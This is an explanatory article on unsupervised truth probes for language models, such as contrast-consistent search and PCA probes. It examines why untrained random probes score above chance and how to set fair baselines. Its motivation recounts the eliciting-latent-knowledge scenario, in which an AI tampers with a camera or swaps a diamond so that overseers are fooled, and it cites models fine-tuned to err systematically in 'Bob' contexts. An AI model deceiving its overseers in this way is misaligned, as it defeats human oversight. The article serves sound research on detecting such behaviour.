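# Random and Logistic-Regression Baselines for Unsupervised Truth Probes

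## Truth probes and the question of added value

An unsupervised truth probe is a small classifier that uses the numbers a language model computes while processing a statement to estimate whether the statement is true. "Unsupervised" means that the probe is trained without true/false labels. Researchers want such probes because a model's output is an unreliable guide to the information inside it. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons for this. A model that learns by imitating human writing may repeat common misconceptions, and a model that learns from human ratings may produce errors that the raters fail to notice. In either case, the model may hold the right answer internally and still output a wrong one. Information that a model holds internally, whether or not its output states it, is called latent knowledge.

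### Where the labels run out

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, gives the standard illustration of the problem. An AI system operates a vault that protects a diamond. One part of the system predicts what the security camera will show after a given sequence of actions, and the system carries out the sequence whose predicted picture looks best to people. Some sequences swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the picture still looks fine. To predict that picture correctly, the predictor must represent the swap or the tampering somewhere in its computation, and the task is to extract that information.

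One approach is to attach a second output, a "reporter", to the predictor and train it on questions that people can answer with confidence, but two different reporters fit such training data equally well. One translates the predictor's internal information into answers, and the other reports what a human would conclude from the video. Their answers agree on every question that people get right and differ when the video fools people. More labels of the same kind do not help with the questions where people are fooled, which are the ones that motivated the exercise, because the same fooled people would supply the labels.

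One response is unsupervised probing, which searches the model's internals, without using labels, for something with the logical properties of truth. Christiano and colleagues treat elicitation as a worst-case theoretical problem, whereas Burns and colleagues study it empirically on existing models. Burns and colleagues therefore test on questions with known answers, withholding the labels from training and using them for scoring.

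### One question, two activations

A language model processes text layer by layer. At each layer and each position in the text it computes a vector of numbers, the activation; in GPT-J, one of the models that Burns and colleagues tested, the vector has 4,096 entries. A linear probe scores an activation $\phi(x)$ by its projection on one direction $\theta$. To turn the score into a probability, the probe adds a constant $b$ and applies the sigmoid function $\sigma$, which squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1:

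$$p(x) = \sigma(\theta^\top \phi(x) + b)$$

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) uses the question "Are cats mammals?" The researcher completes it twice, as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", runs both texts through the model and records the activation at the last position of each. The two texts, called a contrast pair, share their topic, grammar and nearly all their words, so their activations encode much of the same information. They differ only in their final word and in whether they are true.

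The first difference can easily obscure the second. As an invented example, suppose that along some direction "Yes" adds 5 to the score and "No" subtracts 5, while truth adds 1 and falsehood subtracts 1. Suppose also that there is a second question, whose correct answer is "No".

| Text | Truth value | Raw score | Score minus group mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? Yes | true | 6 | +1 |
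| Are cats mammals? No | false | −6 | −1 |
| Is 22+59=237? Yes | false | 4 | −1 |
| Is 22+59=237? No | true | −4 | +1 |

A probe on the raw scores separates "Yes" texts from "No" texts and so answers "Yes" to both questions. The remedy is to average the activations of all the "Yes" texts, average those of all the "No" texts, and subtract from each activation the mean of its own group:

$$\tilde\phi(x_i^+) = \phi(x_i^+) - \mu^+, \qquad \tilde\phi(x_i^-) = \phi(x_i^-) - \mu^-$$

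The plus sign marks the "Yes" member of pair $i$ and the minus sign the "No" member. In the example, the group means are 5 and −5, and subtracting them leaves only the truth value. Burns and colleagues also rescale the activations, a step they consider inessential.

The subtraction works this well only because "Yes" is the correct answer to half of the questions. If it were correct for nine in ten, the group means would move to 5.8 and −5.8, and the scores for the cat question would shrink from ±1 to ±0.2. Burns and colleagues balanced their datasets by correct answer, which requires labels. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* raises this as a possible hidden use of supervision, since someone without the answers could not balance the set.

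### Contrast-consistent search

Contrast-consistent search (CCS), the method that Burns and colleagues proposed, trains $\theta$ and $b$ to minimise a loss with two terms. Write $p^+$ and $p^-$ for the probabilities of truth that the probe assigns to the "Yes" and "No" members of a pair. The consistency term is

$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2$$

and it is zero when the two probabilities add to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. By itself it has a trivial solution: assign 0.5 to everything. The confidence term rules that out by penalising the smaller of the two probabilities:

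$$L_{\text{confidence}} = \min\{p^+, p^-\}^2$$

This term also has a trivial solution, which is to call both statements false. CCS adds the two terms and averages the sum over all pairs. If the probe assigns 0.9 to "Are cats mammals? Yes" and 0.2 to the "No" version, the loss for the pair is 0.01 plus 0.04. Assigning 0.5 to both gives a loss of 0.25, and the constant answer with the lowest loss, 0.4 to both, gives 0.20. Burns and colleagues ran the optimisation ten times, each from a random unit-length direction, and kept the run with the lowest loss.

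The trained probe yields two estimates that the answer is "Yes", namely $p^+$ and $1 - p^-$. CCS averages them:

$$\tilde p = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(p^+ + 1 - p^-\right)$$

An average above 0.5 counts as "Yes", and for the cat question the average is 0.85. The average exceeds 0.5 exactly when $p^+$ exceeds $p^-$. Since the sigmoid preserves order and the constant $b$ cancels, this happens exactly when $\theta^\top(\tilde\phi(x^+) - \tilde\phi(x^-))$ is positive. The answer therefore depends only on the sign of the difference between the two activations after projection onto $\theta$. Any other direction, however it was chosen, can produce answers in the same way.

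### The PCA probe

Burns and colleagues tried a simpler way of choosing the direction, the PCA probe, which the original paper calls CRC-TPC. It computes the difference $\tilde\phi(x_i^+) - \tilde\phi(x_i^-)$ for every pair, finds the direction along which these differences vary most (their first principal component), and splits the questions by the sign of their projection onto it. The reasoning is that the members of a pair are almost identical apart from their truth value, so truth should account for much of the variation in the differences.

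The two methods have more in common than their descriptions suggest. Let $s^+$ and $s^-$ be the projections of a pair's normalised activations on a candidate direction. Because normalisation sets both group means to zero, the variance that PCA maximises is

$$\mathbb{E}[(s^+)^2] + \mathbb{E}[(s^-)^2] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[s^+ s^-]$$

The first two terms correspond to confidence and are larger when scores are far from zero. The last term corresponds to consistency and is larger when the members of a pair receive opposite scores.

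In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) removed each CCS term in turn, using activations from the middle of Meta's Llama-2-7b and 30 random starts per condition. On IMDB film reviews, full CCS reached 87 per cent accuracy, compared with 81 per cent for the confidence term alone and 60 per cent for the consistency term alone. On a set of statements about cities, the figures were 99, 98 and 70 per cent. They attribute this to directions along which activations barely vary. Every score there is near zero and every probability near 0.5, so each pair is consistent regardless of its content. The confidence term blocks this trivial solution and also pulls the probe towards directions of high variance. In contrast pairs, truth often lies along one of those directions, but the term favours high variance even when something other than truth varies most.

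### Which end is "true"?

Neither method determines which side of zero means "true". Reversing the signs of $\theta$ and $b$ turns every probability $p$ into $1 - p$. This leaves the consistency term unchanged. It also leaves the confidence term unchanged for any pair whose probabilities add to one, and for every pair in the symmetrised version that Farquhar and colleagues use. A probe that gets every question right is then as good a solution as its sign-reversed version, which gets every question wrong. PCA has the same ambiguity because a direction and its opposite carry the same variance.

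Sign resolution uses labels to decide which end of the direction counts as "true". Burns and colleagues scored each set of test predictions both ways round and reported the better score. A probe that answers 43 per cent of questions correctly is therefore reported as 57 per cent accurate, and no probe can score below 50. Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, describes this as extracting one bit of information from the test labels. One bit is very little supervision, but it changes how to interpret a score such as 57 per cent.

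Some later work reports AUROC instead of accuracy. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen true item scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, with 0.5 as chance. It does not depend on the choice of threshold, but reversing the sign of the probe's direction turns 0.8 into 0.2.

Burns and colleagues also sketched a way to find the sign without labels. If two statements land on opposite sides, one of them must be false, so their conjunction ("A and B") is also false, and the side it lands on is the "false" side. This method requires a model that represents conjunctions properly. The paper describes it as possible in principle but does not use it in the evaluations.

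### What the 2022 paper reported

The experiments used six models, all small by present standards: T5, UnifiedQA, T0, GPT-J, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. The ten question-answering datasets covered film and product reviews, news topics, textual entailment, story endings, reading comprehension and physical common sense. Burns and colleagues drew 1,000 examples from each dataset (500 from the smallest), trained on 60 per cent of them, tested on the rest, and averaged the results over about nine prompt wordings per dataset.

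They compared CCS mainly with zero-shot prompting, which takes the option the model assigns the higher probability as its answer. Because models often favor one option regardless of the question, they also calibrated this baseline by shifting the threshold until each answer came up half the time. They then trained a logistic regression on the activations with correct labels and treated its score as the ceiling. The averages cover five models and exclude T0 because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets.

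| Method | Labels used | Mean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | none | 62.8 |
| Calibrated zero-shot | none | 67.2 |
| PCA probe | sign only | 70.1 |
| CCS | sign only | 71.2 |
| Logistic regression | full training set | 83.7 |

The headline claim that CCS beats zero-shot accuracy by 4 per cent on average refers to a gain of four percentage points, from 67.2 to 71.2. The gain was 12.7 points for T5, 5.7 for GPT-J, and about 2 each for DeBERTa and UnifiedQA, while on RoBERTa CCS did 2.2 points worse than calibrated prompting. Without T5, the mean gain falls below 2 points. The PCA probe, which has no specially designed loss, came within 1.1 points of CCS.

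Burns and colleagues offered further evidence that the probe had found something related to truth. A probe trained only on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8 per cent accuracy on other datasets, which suggests it hadn't just learned a quirk of one dataset. They also tried to mislead the model by starting the prompts with a series of absurd answers. Calibrated zero-shot accuracy on UnifiedQA dropped from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while CCS went from 82.1 to 83.8. However, they found much the same behaviour when the opening answers were correct, so the unfamiliar format may have caused the drop.

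CCS sometimes did well after training on only one contrast pair, although results varied widely between datasets. Burns and colleagues concluded that truth is a salient feature, meaning that it strongly shapes the activations and is therefore easy to find. The result is equally consistent with many directions separating these examples, in which case training adds little. An untrained probe's score would have helped to distinguish between these explanations, but the paper does not report one. Roger pointed out the omission the following year and reported that untrained probes score far above 50 per cent.

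The choice of floor matters a good deal to the arithmetic. Measured from 50 per cent, the 71.2 of CCS covers 63 per cent of the distance to the logistic-regression ceiling. If the right floor were 65 (a figure picked only for illustration), the same 71.2 would cover a third of it. Compared with what, then, does a probing method add something? There are five candidates:

- guessing, which gives 50 per cent on a balanced test set;
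- a random probe, with the same contrast pairs, normalisation and sign resolution as the method under test but no training;
- a simpler unsupervised method, as the PCA probe is for CCS;
- a supervised probe, usually a logistic regression trained on correct labels;
- the model's own output, which anyone can get by asking the question.

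## Why an untrained probe scores above 50 per cent

Roger's untrained probes averaged about 75 per cent on some of the easier datasets, above the 50 per cent one might expect on yes-or-no questions from a direction chosen without reference to any data. Sign resolution accounts for a small part of the excess, since it lifts even pure guessing slightly above 50 per cent. The larger part comes from salience, because when truth strongly shapes the activations, a random direction will usually point partly along the truth direction.

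### From a random direction to an answer

A random probe is a linear probe whose direction $\theta$ is chosen at random and then kept fixed. Drawing each entry from a standard normal distribution and dividing the vector by its length gives a uniform draw from the unit sphere, so every direction is equally likely. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) use a uniform draw in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. The alternative is to use the starting weights of the method under test without training them. For CCS the two procedures are the same, because Burns and colleagues started every run from a random unit vector. Some software instead draws each starting weight from a fixed interval, which makes some directions more likely than others, but the effect is negligible in a thousand dimensions.

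Everything else stays as it is for the trained method, including the contrast pairs, the normalisation, the test questions and the sign resolution. Write the difference within pair $i$ as

$$\Delta_i = \tilde\phi(x_i^+) - \tilde\phi(x_i^-)$$

Like a trained probe, the random probe answers "Yes" when $\theta^\top \Delta_i$ is positive and "No" when it is negative. Now let $y_i$ be $+1$ if the correct answer is "Yes" and $-1$ if it is "No". The probe is right about question $i$ exactly when

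$$y_i\,\theta^\top \Delta_i > 0$$

The probe's accuracy is therefore the share of the vectors $y_i\Delta_i$ that lie on the positive side of the plane through the origin perpendicular to $\theta$. If these vectors point equally in all directions, any plane through the origin splits them about evenly. If they tend to point in a common direction, most planes leave a clear majority on one side, and sign resolution counts that majority as correct.

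The term "random probe" also covers a different baseline. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appears in the prompt. They then scored ten million random directions on a single activation, taken at the end of the prompt before any answer. Because there was no second activation to subtract, they ranked the questions by their projections and reported AUROC. They chose each direction's sign using easy questions in contexts where the model answers truthfully, then measured its score on hard questions in "Bob" contexts. A random probe can score below 0.5 because the sign chosen on the first set may be wrong for the second. CCS in the same paper uses contrast pairs, so the gap between CCS and these random probes reflects the change of input as well as the training.

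### What sign resolution adds to pure guessing

Suppose a probe carries no information and gets each of $N$ balanced test questions right with probability one half, independently of the others. Its accuracy $A$ has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of $1/(2\sqrt N)$. Sign resolution on the test set replaces $A$ with the larger of $A$ and $1-A$, so a result that falls short of one half by some amount becomes a result that exceeds it by the same amount. For a roughly normal distribution, the average distance from the mean is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.8, standard deviations. Hence

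$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max(A, 1-A)\right] \approx 0.5 + \frac{0.4}{\sqrt N}$$

This gives 54 per cent for 100 questions and 51.3 per cent for 1,000. Most of the test sets that Burns and colleagues used had 400 questions, which gives 52 per cent. For AUROC the constant is slightly larger, about 0.46. Averaging over many datasets does not remove the excess if the researcher chooses the sign separately on each one, because every score in the average is at least 50 per cent. The excess disappears if the researcher chooses the sign using a separate set of labelled questions.

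This effect is too small to explain scores near 75 per cent. After sign resolution, pure guessing averages 75 per cent only when the test set has two or three questions.

The calculation assumes that hits and misses are independent, but a random probe violates this assumption when its answers all depend on the same direction. If that direction is positively correlated with truth, the probe tends to get many questions right together. If the correlation is negative, the probe tends to get many wrong together, and sign resolution turns those errors into correct answers.

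### How salience raises the score

An idealised model, constructed for illustration and not taken from any of the papers, puts numbers on this effect. Suppose that the difference within a pair is

$$\Delta = y\,m + \varepsilon$$

where $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ equally often, $m$ is a fixed vector, and $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian noise. The pairs then form two balanced classes with means $m$ and $-m$. Assume further that the noise is the same in both classes and that its variance is spread evenly over a large number of dimensions, $d$. Salience is the share of the total variance that truth accounts for:

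$$s = \frac{\lVert m\rVert^2}{\lVert m\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\lVert\varepsilon\rVert^2}$$

When there are many dimensions, the noise is almost entirely at right angles to $m$, and its length hardly varies. Nearly all of the vectors $y\Delta$ therefore make about the same angle $\alpha$ with $m$, where $\cos\alpha = \sqrt s$. At $s = 0.5$ the angle is 45 degrees.

Take one such vector and consider the plane that contains both it and $m$. A random $\theta$, projected onto that plane, points in a random direction within it. On a large test set, sign resolution in effect keeps $\theta$ within 90 degrees of $m$, which leaves a half-circle of possible directions. The probe gets the question wrong only if $\theta$ falls in the part of that half-circle more than 90 degrees from $y\Delta$, a wedge of width $\alpha$. The chance of this is $\alpha$ divided by 180 degrees, or one in four when $\alpha$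 is 45 degrees. In general, the average accuracy of a random probe is

$$1 - \frac{\alpha}{\pi} = \frac12 + \frac{\arcsin\sqrt{s}}{\pi}$$

The last column of the following table gives the accuracy of a probe that points exactly along $m$, for 1,024 dimensions.

| Share of variance due to truth, $s$ | Average random probe (%) | One draw in ten exceeds (%) | Best direction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 51.0 | 52.1 | 84.4 |
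| 0.01 | 53.2 | 56.6 | 99.9 |
| 0.1 | 60.2 | 70.8 | over 99.9 |
| 0.25 | 66.7 | 82.9 | over 99.9 |
| 0.5 | 75.0 | 95.0 | over 99.9 |

Individual draws differ because some directions happen to lie closer to $m$ than others. For a given draw the accuracy is

$$\Phi\left(|u|\sqrt{\frac{s}{1-s}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $u$ is, to a good approximation, a standard normal variable that measures how far $\theta$ leans towards $m$. At $s = 0.5$ the square root equals one, and the accuracies spread uniformly between 50 and 100 per cent. One draw in ten then scores above 95 per cent and another one in ten below 55, so a single random probe is a poor estimate of the average (and picking the best of several seeds by test accuracy inflates the result). At $s = 0.1$, fewer than one draw in a million exceeds 95 per cent.

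Without sign resolution, salience would not raise the average accuracy. The directions $\theta$ and $-\theta$ are equally likely, and their accuracies add up to 100 per cent, so the average over all unresolved draws is exactly 50 per cent whatever the value of $s$. Salience spreads the scores out in both directions, and sign resolution then replaces each score $x$ below 50 per cent with $100 - x$.

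The PCA probe also depends on salience but needs much less of it. At $s = 0.01$ in 1,024 dimensions, the variance along $m$ is about eleven times the variance along any direction perpendicular to it. Given enough pairs, PCA therefore finds a direction close to $m$ and scores nearly 100 per cent, while the average random probe scores 53 per cent. PCA only requires truth to account for more variance than any other single direction, whereas a random probe is affected by the combined noise from all directions, which can be large even when the noise in each is small.

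### Why contrast pairs help before any training

The share $s$ refers to differences within pairs, and the share due to truth can be far smaller in single activations. Suppose that the topic and wording of a question contribute 97 units of variance to each activation, truth contributes 1, and noise that is independent between the two texts contributes 2. Truth then accounts for 1 per cent of the variance, and a random probe on single activations, with its threshold at the mean, would average about 53 per cent accuracy.

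Subtracting one member of the pair from the other removes the topic and wording, since both texts share them. The contribution of truth doubles because it has opposite signs in the two texts, so its variance rises from 1 to 4. The two independent noise terms have a combined variance of 4. Truth now accounts for half of the variance, and the average random probe scores 75 per cent.

Normalisation also raises the scores of random probes. Without it, the effect of the appended word would outweigh everything else for most choices of $\theta$, and most random probes would score about 50 per cent on a balanced set. Much of the accuracy attributed to an unsupervised probe therefore comes from the construction of the pairs and the normalisation, and a random probe benefits fully from both.

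### Random separators in learning theory

The argument about angles predates its application to language models. *Random Projection, Margins, Kernels, and Feature-Selection* (Blum, 2006) uses it to prove that a random linear separator is often a weak learner, meaning a classifier that beats chance by a guaranteed amount, however small. The result comes from Blum's earlier work with Nina Balcan.

It applies to data that are linearly separable with margin $\gamma$, meaning that some direction $w$ classifies every example correctly and the cosine of the angle between $w$ and each example is at least $\gamma$ in absolute value. Among random directions within 90 degrees of $w$, the average error is then at most $1/2 - \gamma/\pi$, so a random direction has an error of at most $1/2 - \gamma/4$ with a probability at least proportional to $\gamma$. Blum uses this result in an algorithm that draws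 a random direction, measures its error against the labels, and draws again if the error is too high. The expected number of draws is at most proportional to $1/\gamma$. Boosting, a family of methods for combining weak learners, can then build an accurate classifier from the results.

The margin corresponds to $\sqrt s$ in the Gaussian model. A margin of 0.1 guarantees an average accuracy of at least 53.2 per cent once the direction has the correct sign, which matches the table's entry for $s = 0.01$. However, the margin depends on the worst example in the dataset, so a few ambiguous questions can eliminate it, whereas $s$ describes the data as a whole. For real activations, where even supervised probes make errors, $s$ is more relevant.

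Many random directions together preserve far more information than one. Blum also shows that projecting the data onto a random subspace with enough dimensions keeps them almost perfectly separable, with high probability. The required number of dimensions grows roughly as $1/\gamma^2$ and does not depend on the original number. *Kernels as Features* (Balcan, Blum and Vempala, 2006) obtains a similar count for data described by a kernel, a function that measures the similarity of two examples. It constructs features from random unlabelled examples, and the data remain approximately separable. Both methods create features without labels but still need labels to find the direction that separates the classes. A single random probe skips that step, so it separates the classes only as well as its one direction happens to.

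### High information, low random score

Whitening shows how poorly a random probe's score can reflect the amount of information in the activations. It is a linear transformation that gives the data the same variance, say one unit, in every direction. The total variance is then $d$ units, and truth can account for at most the one unit along its own direction, so $s \le 1/d$. In 1,024 dimensions the average random probe scores 51 per cent or less.

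On data with $s = 0.5$, random probes average 75 per cent. Whitening reduces that average to 51 per cent but leaves the accuracy of the best linear probe unchanged, because every linear probe on the whitened data corresponds to one on the original data. Given enough examples, a supervised probe could therefore do as well as before, although a logistic regression that penalises large weights may change somewhat because the penalty depends on the scale of each coordinate. The PCA probe no longer has a basis for selecting a direction, because all directions now have the same variance.

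Stretching the activations along $m$ can raise the average random score without adding information about any question. With $s = 0.01$ in 1,024 dimensions, a tenfold stretch increases $s$ to about 0.48 and the average random score from 53 to about 74 per cent.

A random probe's score therefore measures how salient truth is in a particular coordinate system. The probe can score near 50 per cent even when the model's activations encode the answers perfectly. Rescaling coordinates by different amounts can change the score, so a random probe has to receive exactly the same preprocessing as the method it is used to test. A random score from another paper, layer or normalisation cannot serve as the baseline.

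### Where real activations depart from the model

The most doubtful assumption is that the noise is spread evenly over many dimensions. If most of the variance lies in a few directions, the amount of noise in a probe's scores depends heavily on how closely $\theta$ aligns with them. In the extreme case, where all of the noise lies along a single axis at right angles to $m$, the average random probe at $s = 0.5$ scores about 81 per cent instead of 75, because many draws largely avoid the noise. Using the formula to infer a share of one half from a measured 75 per cent can therefore overestimate how much of the variance truth accounts for.

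Canavan and colleagues combined random probes into ensembles of 128 or 256. They were concerned that probes along high-variance directions would dominate the combined score, so they tried rescaling each probe's scores to the same variance. This made performance worse on grade-school mathematics problems with an added hint about what a professor believes. The reason may be that the high-variance directions also carried more of the useful signal, but a test on one modified dataset is weak evidence for that.

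The model also assumes that truth shifts the activations by the same vector $m$ on every question. If the vector differs between subjects, a random direction may point towards truth on film reviews and away from it on arithmetic. Choosing the sign separately for each dataset hides this conflict by keeping both scores at or above 50 per cent. Using a single sign for all datasets would reveal the conflict and lower the average score.

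Finally, the variation unrelated to truth may include another feature with two clear values. One example is in LIAR, a benchmark of statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Each statement is labelled for factual correctness and for political leaning, and the two labels are uncorrelated. Most of the methods that Canavan and colleagues tested on LIAR gave answers that followed political leaning more closely than correctness, even when the prompt asked about correctness. The researchers suggest that leaning is the more salient feature. Each label has its own value of $s$ on the same activations, so the same random directions can have a high average score for leaning and a low one for truth.

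## How much of the accuracy of contrast-consistent search comes from its training

CCS has three parts that could each raise its accuracy. The data format is contrast pairs with the group means subtracted. The search fits a direction to those data instead of drawing one at random. The loss, which is the sum of the consistency and confidence terms, determines which direction the search selects. A random probe uses the same format without any search, so its accuracy above guessing measures how much the format adds, plus the small excess from sign resolution. The PCA probe searches the same data with a different objective, so its gain over a random probe measures how much the search adds. The gap between PCA and CCS measures the effect of the loss.

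### Trained probes against their own starting points

Roger compared trained CCS probes with their untrained starting points on two of the models that Burns and colleagues had used: the 11-billion-parameter UnifiedQA, which was trained to answer questions, and GPT-J, which was trained only to predict the next token of ordinary text. For each model, he kept the datasets on which a supervised linear probe reached at least 90 per cent accuracy. He took activations from the last layer (for UnifiedQA, the last layer of the encoder, which reads the input) and ran every experiment with ten random seeds.

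Even on the easier datasets where random probes averaged about 75 per cent, CCS and supervised probes scored above what Roger would expect from lucky random draws. At that average, the Gaussian model implies that the best of ten draws would score about 95 per cent on average, but CCS selects among its runs by loss, not accuracy. Roger also found that runs from different seeds ended in similar directions on the datasets where CCS did well. Luck would not produce that similarity, because random directions in 1,024 or 4,096 dimensions are nearly perpendicular to one another.

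Collin Burns replied that future work should indeed use random probes as a baseline, but he disagreed with Roger that the margin was not huge, since going from 75 to 95 per cent accuracy cuts the error rate fivefold, from 25 to 5 per cent. He also doubted that random probes do this well on most models and datasets. He argued that UnifiedQA's training on question answering should make truth particularly salient, and he recalled that random directions had scored close to chance in an earlier check in one narrow setting.

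An accuracy of 95 per cent for contrast-consistent search (CCS) is 45 points above guessing but only 20 points above a random probe, which scores 75 per cent. The data format therefore accounts for 25 of the 45 points, more than half. CCS still removes 80 per cent of the random probe's error, reducing it from 25 per cent to 5 per cent. The gain in points is the better measure of how much of the accuracy comes from training, while the reduction in error matters more when choosing between the two probes.

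Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023) provide the data to check Burns's doubt in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*. They tested random probes on five datasets: IMDB (film reviews), Amazon (product reviews), BoolQ (yes-or-no reading comprehension), RTE (textual entailment) and AG News (news topics). The models were DeBERTa, GPT-Neo and a smaller UnifiedQA than Roger's. They probed UnifiedQA's encoder and decoder separately, giving 20 combinations of model and dataset, each with 600 training and 400 test questions. The random score is the average for ten untrained vectors, and the CCS score comes from the lowest-loss run of ten.

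The random probes averaged 63.9 per cent. They reached 75 per cent in only three of the 20 combinations, all on film or product reviews, so Burns was right that Roger's figure is unusually high. The following table splits the combinations by Roger's criterion, a supervised accuracy of at least 90 per cent, and averages the per-dataset results in each group.

| Probe | Supervised score at least 90% (11 combinations) | Supervised score below 90% (9 combinations) | All 20 |
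|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 67.5 | 59.4 | 63.9 |
| CCS | 79.6 | 60.6 | 71.0 |
| PCA | 79.0 | 65.9 | 73.1 |
| Supervised | 94.8 | 76.9 | 86.7 |

Lower random scores do not mean larger gains for CCS. Where the supervised probe scores below 90 per cent, it beats the average random probe by more than 17 points, but CCS beats the random probe by only 1.2. Where the supervised probe scores above 90 per cent, CCS's average lead of 12 points combines two very different outcomes. On AG News, CCS scores between 50 and 59 per cent with every model, while the supervised probes score about 95. In the other seven combinations, six with reviews and one with BoolQ, CCS averages 94.4 per cent, within half a point of the supervised score, and random probes average 73.3. Burns quoted almost exactly the same figures for CCS and random probes.

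Training improves accuracy a great deal on some datasets and not at all on others. In eight of the 20 combinations, CCS scores below the average random probe. The worst case is AG News on DeBERTa, where CCS gets exactly half of the questions right and random probes average 65 per cent. The direction CCS found there presumably follows some feature of the pairs other than truth.

### Many directions with similar accuracy

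A probe that beats its random baseline on each dataset might still rely on a different quirk of each one. To test this, Roger trained one CCS probe on all the datasets that a model could solve and scored it on each. It did about as well as probes trained on a single dataset. In a similar, earlier comparison on all of their datasets, Burns and colleagues found that joint training barely changed mean accuracy, from 71.2 to 71.5 per cent, though T0 gained about 7 points and RoBERTa lost 2.

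These results are evidence against the probe relying on separate quirks of each dataset. A single direction scoring above 50 per cent on several datasets is not remarkable in itself, because any random direction can do so once its sign is right. Roger's combined probe is informative because it reached about 92 per cent on UnifiedQA, far above what a typical random direction achieves.

Roger then tested whether CCS had found the only direction of this kind. He trained a second CCS probe whose direction had to be orthogonal (at right angles) to the first probe's, then a third orthogonal to both, and so on for 20 rounds. Average accuracy fell only slightly, especially on UnifiedQA, where the second probe still reached about 91 per cent.

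Twenty mutually orthogonal directions can all do well even though good directions are very rare among random draws. Accuracy depends on how closely a direction points towards $m$, the difference between the mean activation of true texts and that of false texts. The squared cosines between $m$ and any set of mutually orthogonal directions add up to at most one, so twenty directions that share this total equally can each have a cosine of 0.22. A typical random direction in 1,024 dimensions has a cosine of about 0.03. In the Gaussian model with truth at a tenth of the variance, a cosine of 0.22 is enough for 99 per cent accuracy, while 0.03 gives about 63 per cent.

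Roger and Burns disagreed about what follows from this. Burns had suggested that a model represents only a few truth-like features, so a little extra information would identify the one that matches its beliefs. Roger objected that there are at least 20 candidates. He added that combinations of good candidates are often good too, so selecting the right one takes at least 20 bits. Burns replied that many planes can separate two well-separated clusters in a high-dimensional space. If 20 directions sort the questions into the same two groups, he would treat them as equivalent for his purposes.

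The results of Fry and colleagues include a clear example of such equivalence, in which nearly perpendicular directions give almost the same classification. On IMDB with DeBERTa, CCS answers 95.5 per cent of the test questions correctly and PCA 95.0 per cent, so the two probes agree on at least 90.5 per cent of the questions. Yet the average cosine between the PCA direction and the directions of 20 CCS probes is only 0.055.

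This supports Burns's reading but doesn't settle the dispute. Two probes with accuracies of 92 and 91 per cent could still disagree on as many as 17 per cent of the questions, and those could include the cases that motivate research on latent knowledge. Finding out requires comparing the probes' answers question by question, because a count of accurate directions doesn't show where they disagree.

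### Removing the difference of means

Roger's next experiment used labels to compute $m$ and then removed the component of every activation along it. With $u$ as the unit vector in the direction of $m$, the new activation is

$$\hat\phi(x) = \tilde\phi(x) - \left(u^\top \tilde\phi(x)\right)u$$

After this single removal, the accuracy of newly trained CCS probes and supervised probes fell to about 50 per cent. Removing the direction that CCS had found made almost no difference, as the second orthogonal probe had already shown.

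Roger concluded that one direction carries all the linearly available information about truth and that CCS does not find it. That makes CCS a poor tool for ablation experiments, in which researchers delete a feature from a model's activations to see how the model behaves without it. Logistic regression seemed to have about the same weakness. Burns agreed about ablation but found the result encouraging, since it suggested to him that there is a single truth-like feature. He proposed using CCS's answers to split the texts into two groups and taking the difference between the group means, which might recover the better direction without labels.

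Other readers objected that the result may reflect linear algebra more than anything specific to language models. Removing $m$ gives true and false texts the same mean. A linear classifier relies on a shift between the two groups, so it cannot separate them if their shapes are otherwise similar. One reader generated artificial data in which two separate coordinates each predicted the label, and linear classifiers failed there too once the difference of means was removed. Roger answered that this does not always happen, because a few outliers can move a mean a long way without affecting most of the data, and an accurate classifier can then survive the removal.

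Because of this objection, the experiment is weaker evidence about how many truth features the model has. For the same reason, the experiment is consistent with the 20 orthogonal probes. Suppose every true text sits at the point $(1, 1, \dots, 1)$ and every false text at $(-1, -1, \dots, -1)$. Each coordinate axis then classifies the texts perfectly, and the axes are orthogonal. But removing the single component along the diagonal moves every text to the origin, which destroys all of the information.

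### Accurate answers from inaccurate probabilities

If CCS worked by finding a direction with the logical properties of truth, its probabilities should remain confident and consistent on new questions. Roger found that the CCS loss on test data sometimes exceeded 0.2, the loss from assigning every statement a probability of 0.4. The histogram in the original paper, with probabilities gathered near 0 and 1, shows training data, a fact since added to its caption. When Roger plotted the same histogram for test data, many averaged probabilities lay near 0.5. The probe often assigned both members of a pair a probability near 1, or both a probability near 0.

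A badly inconsistent probe can still give the right answer. Suppose the correct answer is "Yes" and the probe assigns 0.95 to the "Yes" text and 0.90 to the "No" text. The consistency term is $0.85^2$, or about 0.72, and the confidence term is 0.81, for a loss of about 1.53. The averaged probability of "Yes" is the mean of 0.95 and $1 - 0.90$, or 0.525, so CCS answers "Yes", which is correct.

Roger attributed the high test loss to overfitting. CCS already used weight decay, a mild penalty on large weights, and without it the test loss rose sharply and accuracy fell somewhat. Burns considered the difference between training and test data less important for an unsupervised method, because a researcher can include the questions of interest in the unlabelled training set. He viewed CCS mainly as a way of finding accurate clusters. His argument supports the accuracy figures, but not the interpretation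 of the outputs as probabilities.

Fry and colleagues recommend abandoning that interpretation. With UnifiedQA on BoolQ, the encoder probe produced much more confident outputs than the decoder probe, whose outputs clustered around 0.5. Yet the encoder probe was right on only about 52 per cent of the test questions, while the decoder probe was right on about 98 per cent. High confidence and consistency therefore do not show which probe is accurate, even though the loss rewards both.

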